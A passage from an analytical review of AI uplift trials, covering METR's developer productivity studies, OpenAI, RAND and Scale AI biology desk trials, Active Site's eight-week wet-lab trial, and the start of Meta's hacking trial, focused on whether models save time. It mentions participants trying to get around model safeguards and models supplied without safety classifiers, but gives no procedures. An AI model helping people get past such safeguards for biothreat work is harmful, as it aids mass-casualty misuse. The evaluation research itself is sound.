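Recording how each person's answer changes during a task is better, because researchers can then see when each group first reaches a given score instead of predicting it. If the control group never reaches that score, they can say only that it would need longer than the time allowed. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, asked participants for their best guess and their confidence at regular intervals, on tasks that lasted up to 13 hours.

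### Self-rated difficulty and workload

Participants' ratings of task difficulty are only a rough guide to tedium, because most participants do the task once, with or without a model, and have little to compare it with. Someone who expected the model to do everything may rate the work as harder than a control participant who expected to struggle. Self-assessments can also miss large differences in performance. In the essay experiment, participants rated their own critical thinking almost the same across conditions.

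The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s, is a more detailed questionnaire. People rate a task from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed. In the original version, they also look at each of the 15 possible pairs of scales and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. The overall score is the average of the six ratings, weighted by how many times the person chose each scale. Many researchers leave out the weights and use a plain average.

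An overall score can hide opposite changes, such as less time pressure but more frustration with wrong answers, so the separate scales are usually more informative. Hong and colleagues found similar levels of frustration, effort and perceived performance in both groups throughout their trial. The AI models may still have made the work less laborious, because sessions lasted four hours for everyone, and a participant who finished one step quickly could move on to the next, which might be just as frustrating. A model could halve a project's total effort without making any single session feel easier.

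### Believed and measured speed in METR's trials

People are also poor judges of whether AI saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI tools were allowed for each task. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

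The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. A study that relies on participants' overall impressions could therefore find a time saving where AI had slowed them down. The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but reporting the time for one task is easier than judging the effect of AI across months of work.

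Someone misusing a model may keep going longer because they believe it is speeding up the project, even if that belief is false.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

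METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to that condition. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR concluded that the true saving was probably larger than the estimate, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger.

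The first trial may have had a milder version of the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR's *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its research page, listed no newer trial of developers in September 2026, but METR has gathered other kinds of evidence since the second trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but increasing the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR is wary of both numbers because developers had misjudged their speed so badly in 2025. In November 2026, it also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That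 estimate draws on performance data, staffing figures, surveys and interviews, so it does not replace a trial of individual developers.

The gap between speed and value arises partly because people with AI take on different work, such as building a data dashboard they would otherwise have skipped. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes the time AI saves on tasks people did before from the time it saves on tasks they choose once they have it. Misuse trials usually set the tasks in advance, so they don't measure any change in what an attacker would attempt.

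Developers' reluctance to work without AI, which spoiled METR's second trial, is some evidence that people give up on tasks when the work takes more effort. The developers had a median of ten years in open-source work, and they avoided tasks that they could presumably have finished, even though METR would have paid them for the hours. This is weak evidence about attackers, however. The developers could do the withheld tasks with AI outside the trial, so they lost little by avoiding them, and people who are used to AI may find unaided work more unpleasant than people who have never had it.

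### Why paid volunteers seldom quit

Most trials remove the usual reasons for giving up. In the laboratory trial, participants had an equipped laboratory, materials and a schedule of 39 sessions, and 84% attended at least 35. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, most people on the written tasks were staff who worked on site for an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers. Being paid this way gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to hurry or stop. A person planning an attack alone would have to find the time, pay for materials and keep going without anyone expecting them to turn up.

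Paying trial participants can hide most of a model's effect on persistence. In the earlier example of a ten-step project, a model that halved the share of people who quit at each step, from 20% to 10%, roughly tripled the number who finished. If wages and supervision have already reduced that share to 2%, and the model halves it to 1%, the proportion who finish rises only from 82% to 90%. A trial with paid participants would therefore find a small difference, even though the model would roughly triple the number of unpaid people who finish.

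Volunteers may also give up sooner than attackers, because they do not care about the result. A fanatic might work for years on a task that a student would abandon in a week. Trials with paid participants can overstate or understate how long attackers would persist, and timing participants more accurately would not correct this.

A trial could measure quitting more directly by paying everyone a fixed sum whether or not they finished, setting no schedule and recording when each person stopped. This would show whether access to a model makes people work longer on a tedious task when they are free to leave. It would still not reproduce an attacker's motives or fear of arrest.

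## Biology trials done at a desk

In many biology trials, participants research answers to questions or plan an imaginary attack without handling any materials. A model could plausibly save a lot of time on this work, since most of it is searching, reading and checking. The largest early trial timed participants and found no saving, but its tasks were short and its groups were small.

### Half-hour research tasks

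In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version. Each person did five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours.

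The trial compared the groups on accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and self-rated difficulty. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the gain in accuracy would have been significant if total accuracy had been the only measure. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved experts or students time, and no significant difference in how hard they rated the tasks.

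Ten months earlier, the GPT-4 system card had reported savings of up to several hours. The two findings are compatible, because each task in the trial took about 20 to 30 minutes on average, too short for anyone to save several hours. The experts who tested GPT-4 for the system card may also have asked questions whose answers were harder to find. In the trial, participants' search histories showed that even quite dangerous material was easier to find than OpenAI had expected, so GPT-4 could save them less searching.

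The trial could also have missed a moderate saving in time, because with about 25 people in each arm it could detect only very large effects, as OpenAI acknowledged. The smallest saving it could reliably detect depends on how much people's times varied. Suppose a task took 25 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of ten minutes. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level would then have an 80% chance of detecting a saving of about seven minutes, or more than a quarter of the task. But the trial made 50 comparisons, with five measures on five tasks in two groups. If the correction for multiple comparisons divided the 5% threshold by 50, the saving would have to be nearly 12 minutes, or almost half the task, for the same chance of detection.

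Ten of those comparisons measured time, so a saving of a third on every task would probably have shown up in at least one of them, though a saving of a tenth probably would not have.

Participants were under little time pressure. Only two of the 100 failed to finish within five hours, and the median participant took about three. Someone who found an answer sooner with GPT-4 could therefore have used the time saved to add detail, which would lengthen the answer without changing the recorded time. The results fit this explanation, since people with GPT-4 opened fewer web pages per question and wrote longer answers. The results would also fit if language models produce wordy text and participants copied it.

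Students spent some of any time GPT-4 saved them dealing with refusals. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and OpenAI observed that students spent a non-trivial amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. Experts had almost no refusals, so refusals cannot explain why they also showed no time saving.

### Plans written in a fixed number of hours

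The task in RAND's study, also from January 2024, was much longer. Mouton and colleagues had 12 teams of three people plan a biological attack on behalf of one of four fictional groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model from the summer of 2023. Each team generally included someone who knew biology, someone who knew language models and a strategist.

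Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, rated the finished plans from 1 to 9. The viability score was the geometric mean of a plan's biological and operational ratings (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that is weak in either area. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, so its viability was 2.37, below the simple average of 2.88.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one (p = 0.64). The study could have detected only a difference of about one point or more, and no plan came close to being workable. A team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. The highest score, 5.24, went to an extra team of people skilled at getting around safeguards, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success mainly to careful reading of published research. That score is probably a little high, because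 the plan did not go through the full scoring process, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

This design could not show whether the models saved time, because the specialists saw only the final plans. If plans improved until they scored 3.5 and then leveled off, a team with a model might reach that score after 30 of the 80 hours allowed per member, and a team without one after 70. Both teams would submit plans worth 3.5, so the scores would not reflect the 40-hour difference.

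The only evidence on speed comes from chat logs and what the teams said afterwards, and it is mixed. One team said its model "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the published literature. Another said its model "maybe slowed us down even", partly because they had to check its answers. A third sometimes needed four or five attempts to get a reply and wished the model were faster. The plan from the team that reported saving time scored lower than the internet-only plan for the same scenario, while the plan from the team that thought it might have been slowed down scored higher than its internet-only counterpart. With so few teams, these differences could easily be chance, but they give no reason to trust the teams' impressions of how much the models helped.

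Much of the lost time came from refusals, short replies and unreliable answers. These problems were specific to the models of 2023, so they are poor evidence about how much time current models save.

### When the internet-only group does not catch up

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study by Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Their 57 novices could spend much longer on each question than OpenAI's participants had spent on each task. Ten, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini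 2.5 Pro, and participants could compare answers from several models.

There were eight sets of tasks, and novices with models scored higher on seven. These are some of the average scores, out of 1:

| Tasks | Time limit | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 0.104 | 0.413 |
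| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 5 hours | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 0.582 | 0.534 |

Zhang and colleagues report that, overall, novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is a ratio of odds rather than of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, p/(1 − p). An accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053, and multiplying those by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. This is close to the study's own estimate that models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The two ratios differ more when the starting accuracy is higher. If the control group had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would have raised accuracy to about 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

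Participants submitted their best guesses every 30 minutes. The control group's scores stayed nearly flat, while scores in the group with models rose over time on most task sets. Scale AI says that the advantage often grew as people spent longer. On most of these tasks, the control group, which had only the internet, showed no sign of reaching the other group's score within the time allowed, so it makes little sense to measure the models' benefit there in hours saved.

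The half-hourly guesses suggest that the models helped quickly. For questions with several correct options, Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each guess was from the right combination, and the group with models was closer at every checkpoint. The control group hardly improved, so people with models were probably closer after half an hour than the control group was at the end.

However, flat scores over 90 minutes do not show what a patient person could achieve with more time. Someone with no training in biology may learn little about virology in an afternoon but a good deal in three months. Participants could also stop early if they felt they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint, so the flat scores may partly reflect people who had given up on a question. This is a small-scale version of the attrition that most trials miss.

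The comments that participants wrote after each task give some idea of where the control group's time went. One person watched a whole video course to understand an algorithm that they thought a model could have explained in answer to a single question. Another found the available sources far too complex to follow. A third expected that a model would have substantially cut their research time. These participants had no model and were guessing at how much one would have helped, but their comments describe difficulties that a model might remove.

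The novices probably could have saved more time. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the figures were 0.605 and 0.422. A novice who pasted each question into the best model and copied its answer would usually have scored higher in a few minutes than the average participant did with up to 90 minutes. But the novices had no way of knowing which model was best or when to trust it, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, they did better with models than any model did alone.

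Novices with models outscored experts working without AI on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. On the virology test, novices averaged 0.277 and experts 0.222. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the result does not show that a novice with a model works as fast as an expert.

### Equal scores on the longest task

Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task, comes closest to equal accuracy. The control group averaged 0.582 and the group with models averaged 0.534, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only about 15 people took part, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

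Everyone received the key published paper and had two hours to study it. They then worked through six parts in order, with a limit of one hour for the first and two hours for each of the others. The groups tied on the first part, people with models did better on the fourth, and the control group did better on the second, third and fifth. The instructions for the sixth part mistakenly left out a required section, so the researchers marked that part on seven criteria instead of ten. The omission mainly affects comparisons with models working alone, because both groups of people had the same instructions.

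Zhang and colleagues think the scores were similar because participants were given the paper and had to interpret it rather than search for sources. This seems plausible, and if it is right, the trial removed the work where a model was most likely to save time. A real novice would first have to learn that the paper existed and recognise that it was the right one. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that models add nothing to such a project from start to finish.

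Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether people with models finished sooner. They recorded how many minutes each person took and asked participants to estimate how long they would have taken in the other group. They plot both sets of times but report no averages or statistical test for either in the text, and they draw no conclusion about speed. The estimates would be weak evidence anyway, since even METR's programmers, who had worked both with and without AI, misjudged its effect on their speed.

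Two participants' comments suggest that models could have either shortened or lengthened the work. One person in the control group thought a model would have sped up the work but was less necessary than on tasks that required more searching. One person with access to models said that the models wrote up routine steps very quickly, but that every number still had to be checked against the original source.

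### Easier but more frustrating

Participants with models rated the tasks as clearly easier than the control group did, whose difficulty ratings clustered between 8 and 10 out of 10. But models seemed to make people more frustrated. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to look for signs of frustration in participants' comments, with each writer's group concealed. After statistical adjustment, the share of responses with such signs was 38.6 percentage points higher among people with models (95% confidence interval 10 to 65). The researchers suggest that models took over tedious work but also produced long, confusing text and sometimes failed.

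The way Zhang and colleagues collected the comments may also explain the difference in frustration. They asked people with models to describe times when a model had been "unhelpful, misleading, or frustrating", which invites complaints about frustration, but asked the control group about roadblocks and how a model might have helped. The result also depends heavily on the adjustment. Without it, 31% of participants with models showed frustration at least once, compared with 22% of those without. The adjusted estimate for feeling overwhelmed was about 40 points higher with models, but the unadjusted shares were 10% with models and 21% without. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the unadjusted figures to compare the groups, but this reversal makes it hard to put much weight on the exact size of either effect.

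If the frustration is real, it could offset some of the effect of saved time, because an irritated person may quit a task even though it has become easier. But people with models were also more confident at every checkpoint, which could keep them working on a long project. Confidence could also lead them to stop checking a wrong answer. Among people who said they were 100% confident, the average score was only about 0.45 with models and 0.35 without.

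Refusals seem to have caused little of the frustration. About 90% of participants with models gave no sign in their comments of difficulty getting past safeguards. Nobody measured how much time participants lost to refusals, but the contrast with the complaints of RAND's teams suggests that safeguards slowed people less in this study than in 2023.

### From written answers to laboratory work

Desk trials have not established how much time models save on biological research. The only clear finding that models saved no time comes from tasks that took about half an hour, and the study that found the largest gains in accuracy drew no conclusion about time. These results don't rule out a model saving days of reading on a real project.

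All three trials also stopped before physical work. Mouton and colleagues scored written plans and expected them to be harder to carry out than to write. OpenAI tested access to information, and Scale AI's study was entirely digital. Gains at a desk may not carry over to a laboratory. In a laboratory study by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of novices with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

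## The eight-week laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a working laboratory to test whether AI models would help them. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or were brief, so this trial is the best evidence so far on whether models save novices time in a laboratory.

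### Five tasks and 156 hours

Participants came from the Boston area and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Each person could attend 39 four-hour weekday sessions and earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if they completed the protocol.

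The trial had five tasks: micropipetting (measuring very small volumes of liquid), cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA), virus production, and RNA quantification (measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains). Together they stand in for the longer process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used a harmless virus that cannot replicate on its own. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production.

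Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from, because two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed those from different groups.

The group with models could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally filter dangerous requests. Firewalls blocked the internet-only group from using AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Four people in that group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change any of the conclusions. The rules also forbade studying the tasks at home, so participants had to fit both reading and laboratory work into the same 156 hours, and anyone who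 found information faster had more time for experiments.

### Few people finished

The completion rates were 5.2% with models (four of 77 people) and 6.6% without them (five of 76). The test of whether models helped gave a P value of 0.759, so there was no sign of a benefit. But nine successes are too few to estimate either group's rate precisely. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

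Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher rates. Their pilot work suggested that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. Even a tripling of the odds, which would raise the success rate to about 17%, had a 27% chance of being missed.

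The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical analysis that they designed after seeing the results. It suggests that models make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, it estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the group with models did slightly worse there, with an observed ratio of 0.79. The estimate is higher because the analysis assumes that a model has similar effects on different tasks, so the results from the other tasks raise it. It is therefore not separate evidence that models helped people finish. The analysis is more useful for casting doubt on very large effects, such as a tripling of the success rate.

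### Six days sooner in cell culture

Hong and colleagues compared times using restricted mean survival time, which also counts people who never succeed. A negative difference means the group with models spent less time without success.

| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with models | Difference in days (95% interval) | P value for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | −3.25 (−10.17 to 3.67) | 0.36 |
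| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | −6.02 (−11.05 to −0.98) | 0.02 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | +0.41 (−1.51 to 2.33) | 0.68 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | −1.41 (−4.01 to 1.19) | 0.29 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | −0.77 (−1.88 to 0.34) | 0.18 |
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | +0.11 (−1.30 to 1.52) | 0.88 |

In cell culture, counting up to a cut-off of about 53 days, people with models spent an average of 33.3 days without success, compared with 39.3 days for the internet-only group. These are calendar days, so the difference is about four laboratory sessions, or 16 hours of work. Half of the group with models had succeeded by day 31, and half of the internet-only group by day 45. The median number of attempts needed was three with models and four without.

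If the 14 extra people per hundred who succeeded with models had each finished 20 days before the cut-off, they would account for just under three of the six days. The rest would come from people who would have succeeded without models but finished sooner with them.

The result could still be a fluke, because the table contains six tests of time. If models made no difference and the tests were independent, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one P value of 0.02 or lower. The simplest correction multiplies the P value by six, which gives about 0.12. Hong and colleagues did not apply this correction to their task results, arguing that each task tests a distinct skill and that a correction would be too cautious. That argument is reasonable for someone who wanted to know about cell culture from the start, but less convincing if cell culture stands out only because it produced the one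 significant difference. Before they knew who was in which group, the researchers had planned to compare times, but only as an exploratory analysis.

Other cell culture results were also better in the group with models, including the success rate (P = 0.059). However, these results come from the same people doing the same task, so they would probably all be better even if that group just happened to include more people with a talent for it.

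Models may also have saved time on micropipetting, although the difference in restricted mean time had a P value of 0.36. Half of the people with models succeeded within about two days, compared with three days for the internet-only group. A log-rank test, which compares how quickly the two groups succeed over the whole trial, favoured the group with models (one-sided P = 0.016). The restricted mean is a poor way to detect such a small saving here because most of each group's average comes from the roughly one-fifth of participants who never succeeded, each of whom can contribute as many as 53 days.

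The lack of a significant time difference on the harder tasks is weak evidence against time savings, because so few people succeeded. About 17% of participants completed molecular cloning. If models had let all of them finish ten days sooner, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only 1.7 days, less than the margin of error of about 1.9 days. The near-zero difference for the core sequence is even weaker evidence, since it depends on nine people.

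Participants could also work on several tasks at once, which makes the cell culture result harder to interpret. A group that spent more of its sessions on cell culture would finish it sooner and fall behind on other tasks, without saving any time overall. The group with models did slightly worse at cloning, which is consistent with this shift in effort but also with the models giving bad advice about cloning. The virus production results are mild evidence against a shift in effort, because participants had to make progress in cell culture before they could start producing virus, and the group with models did somewhat better at both.

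### Progress through the steps

Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the share of participants who reached the step was higher in the group with models than in the group without. The exception was the final step of molecular cloning. In its own summary, Active Site counts 17 steps and puts the group with models ahead at 16 of them.

The 22 steps are closer to four independent comparisons than to 22. People who reach the fourth step of a task have already passed the first three, so a group that gets ahead early will usually stay ahead. The same participants also took part in all four tasks, so even the tasks are not fully independent. Treating the steps as separate coin tosses would put the chance of such a lopsided result at about five in a million, which is too low.

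The researchers' statistical analysis avoids this mistake by using only the furthest step each person reached in a task. They estimated the probability that models improve a novice's odds of getting further, which ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. At the lower end, there is still about a one in five chance that models did not help with that task or made it harder.

The analysis also assumes that models raise the odds by the same proportion at every step of a task, so it cannot show whether they help at the beginning but not at the end. That pattern would matter most if the last step is the bottleneck.

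The cloning results look a little like that pattern. Of the 22 people with models who reached an intermediate milestone, 12 went on to succeed, compared with 14 of the 18 who reached it in the internet-only group. RNA quantification was similar. Eight of the 14 people who reached the milestone with models succeeded, compared with five of the seven who reached it without them. These numbers are too small to establish that models stopped helping. Models may also have helped weaker participants, who were less likely to finish anyway, reach the milestone.

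Hong and colleagues argue that progress matters even for people who did not finish, because someone who has reached a late step is more likely to succeed eventually than someone who failed at the start. The trial ended after eight weeks, but an attacker can keep going. The people who were ahead in August might have finished in October if the remaining steps mostly take practice, but not if those steps require a skill that most novices would not acquire even with several more months of work. Because nobody continued after the trial ended, its results do not show which is true.

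### Effort, quitting and wrong advice

The trial showed little sign that models reduced friction. People who had them were not clearly less frustrated or less likely to leave. In the first week, both groups gave the same average ratings for effort (5.7) and frustration (5.1). By the eighth week, the average rating for effort was 5.1 with models and 5.4 without, and for frustration it was 4.1 with models and 4.5 without. These gaps are small, since individual ratings typically varied by about two points.

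Attendance was also similar. Thirteen of the 77 people with models left early or missed too many sessions, as did 12 of the 76 without them. This is some evidence against a large effect on quitting, although the hourly wage could have kept people coming who would otherwise have quit. People could also have abandoned a task while still coming to the laboratory. The time comparisons don't show whether models affected quitting, because they treat people who left as missing from that day on, which removes any effect of models on leaving.

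The best evidence that models reduced friction is that a larger share of participants with models than without them began each of the later tasks. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice has a lot of work to do before starting an experiment, such as finding an approach and working out which materials it needs. Models may have made that first stage less daunting, but they did not make it more reliable. Participants with models requested cloning materials faster, but their requests were correct no more often.

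Between the second week and the eighth, participants with models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet-only group grew more convinced that models would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph would be an obvious way to ask what had gone wrong. Heavier users of the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

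People may have lost a great deal of time because of the models' mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where people with models had failed at cloning. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 then succeeded, which suggested that most of them failed because they lacked practical skill.

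But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four chose the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people attempting something that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans treat 41% as an upper estimate of success at the practical work, since the people who chose wrongly might also have been worse at it.

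An attempt that uses the wrong materials fails however well someone carries it out, so the time spent on it is wasted. This could explain why the models helped people start sooner but did not help more of them finish. However, the counts cover only people with access to models, so they do not show whether the internet-only group chose better materials. If both groups made equally many mistakes, the models neither reduced the problem nor added to it.

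### Whether the trial shows that models add little risk

The argument that the trial found no real uplift starts with the registered outcome, on which the group with models did slightly worse. Researchers name a main outcome in advance so that they cannot search through dozens of results for an interesting one. The conditions also favoured the models in some respects. Participants had strong models without safety classifiers, four hours of training in how to use them, and a fixed number of hours in which any time saved on reading could go into experiments. If models saved enough time to matter, more people with models should have finished within the eight weeks.

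This is a good argument against a very large effect, but a weaker one against a moderate effect, because the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also holds only if the models saved time on the right tasks. A participant who finished cell culture four sessions early still had to complete cloning, and many were following cloning advice that could not work.

Hong and colleagues conclude that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase completion of complex laboratory work, but did give a modest benefit that does not show up when counting only those who finished. The finding on completion rests on a registered test with few successes, and the finding of a modest benefit rests on many exploratory results that mostly point the same way. The evidence probably supports a small benefit in getting started and in cell culture, but it does not show that novices with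 models would have produced a virus sooner.

Some people lowered their estimates of the danger because of the completion rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core sequence. The virologists' median forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

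The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with models succeeded and 5% of the others did, their median estimate was 0.7%. Parry and colleagues do not report asking about a trial in which models saved weeks but left the completion rate unchanged, so it is unclear how much time savings alone would change the forecasters' estimates.

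Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, also thinks the results justify somewhat lower estimates of current risk. But in a post for METR (2026), he warns that trials like this one could underestimate how much models help in the real world, because participants may be slow to learn how to use the models and because other people take months to build useful tools around a new one. He adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials underestimate or overestimate that help overall.

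The trial also left out parts of a real project. Hong and colleagues supplied a laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask participants to combine their results into one continuous project. The trial would not have measured any time a model might save on obtaining equipment or planning the whole project. But those steps could also delay a novice by far more than the six days that models appeared to save.

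Another disagreement is about which barriers the trial revealed. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, contrasts the trial with the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on desk-based tasks, and concludes that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. It raises the possibility that a novice could use AI to design an experiment and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. That person would avoid many of the physical difficulties in the trial, and the time saved on desk work would be a larger share of the project.

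The transcripts complicate this contrast, because about half of the people who requested cloning materials made mistakes that they could have avoided at a computer. Better advice could therefore raise success rates even if novices' manual skills don't improve. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on inexperience as a barrier to misuse, since the simplest routes need only basic laboratory skills. The cell culture results give this some support, because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded without learning from an experienced colleague, which specialists often assume is necessary.

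### Trials with trained biologists

Some critics of the trial think it tested the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they are likely to benefit from each new generation of models before novices do. If developers wait until a trial shows that novices can finish the tasks, models may already have been speeding up more capable people for some time. Past attackers have included people with relevant training, such as the members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo who held science degrees.

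The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder with a disease, a country of 300 million would contain 300 such people, while 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include 0.2 on average. The biologists could still account for much of the risk if they were hundreds of times more likely to succeed, but nobody has measured that ratio.

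For trained people, completion time is probably a better measure than whether they finish. Most of them could finish a familiar task with or without a model, so the success rates would be similar, and nearly everyone would have a completion time to compare. Biologists differ enormously in experience, so researchers could use a crossover trial, in which each biologist does one task with a model and a similar task without it. Half would start with the model, and the researchers would compare each person's two times. A finding that models cut the time for a standard task by 40% among biologists a few years past their doctorates would bear directly on whether saved time adds to risk.

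Such a trial would need two equally hard tasks, and someone who learned a shortcut from the model on the first task could reuse it on the second. Biologists who rely on AI might also refuse to work without it, as many of the programmers in METR's second trial did. If the task were new research instead of an established procedure, even defining success would be hard. In the same post for METR, Righetti expects studies of expert teams to be much harder to run than the novice trial, and therefore thinks researchers should start piloting them now.

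### Newer models

The participants used models that are well over a year old, and four new leading models came out during the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered people at cloning, and handle poorly written prompts much better. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect, including on time, if fewer people spent weeks on attempts that could not succeed. Testing the models' answers cannot show whether it would, because a novice still has to follow the advice correctly.

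Results from a repeat trial have been slow to arrive. Active Site has committed to repeating the trial, and Righetti would like to see one about every six months, but the first cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. In September 2026, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited the 2025 results in its discussion of laboratory work. In November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans described studies with more advanced models as still to come.

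Parry and colleagues' forecasters gave a median prediction that 7% of people with models would complete the core sequence in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. With groups of the same size, it would be hard to distinguish either figure from the 6.6% that the internet-only group achieved in 2025. If those forecasts are right, a repeat would need many more participants, or tasks that more people can finish, to show whether newer models save novices time.

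## Hacking trials

Researchers can measure time more easily in hacking than in biology, because all the work happens at a keyboard, nobody has to wait for cells to grow, and a log of typed commands shows when each person broke in. Many trials use "capture the flag" challenges, in which participants break into a practice computer, often to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Meta and RAND both used these challenges to compare how fast people work with and without an AI chatbot. Novices seemed to save time in both trials, though neither result was statistically significant. By the time RAND published its trial in May 2026, newer AI systems could complete the same challenges almost unaided.

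### Meta's one-hour sessions

In July 2024, Meta published safety tests of its Llama 3 models. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of the largest model with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in hacking. The other half, the novices, had technical backgrounds but no hacking expertise.

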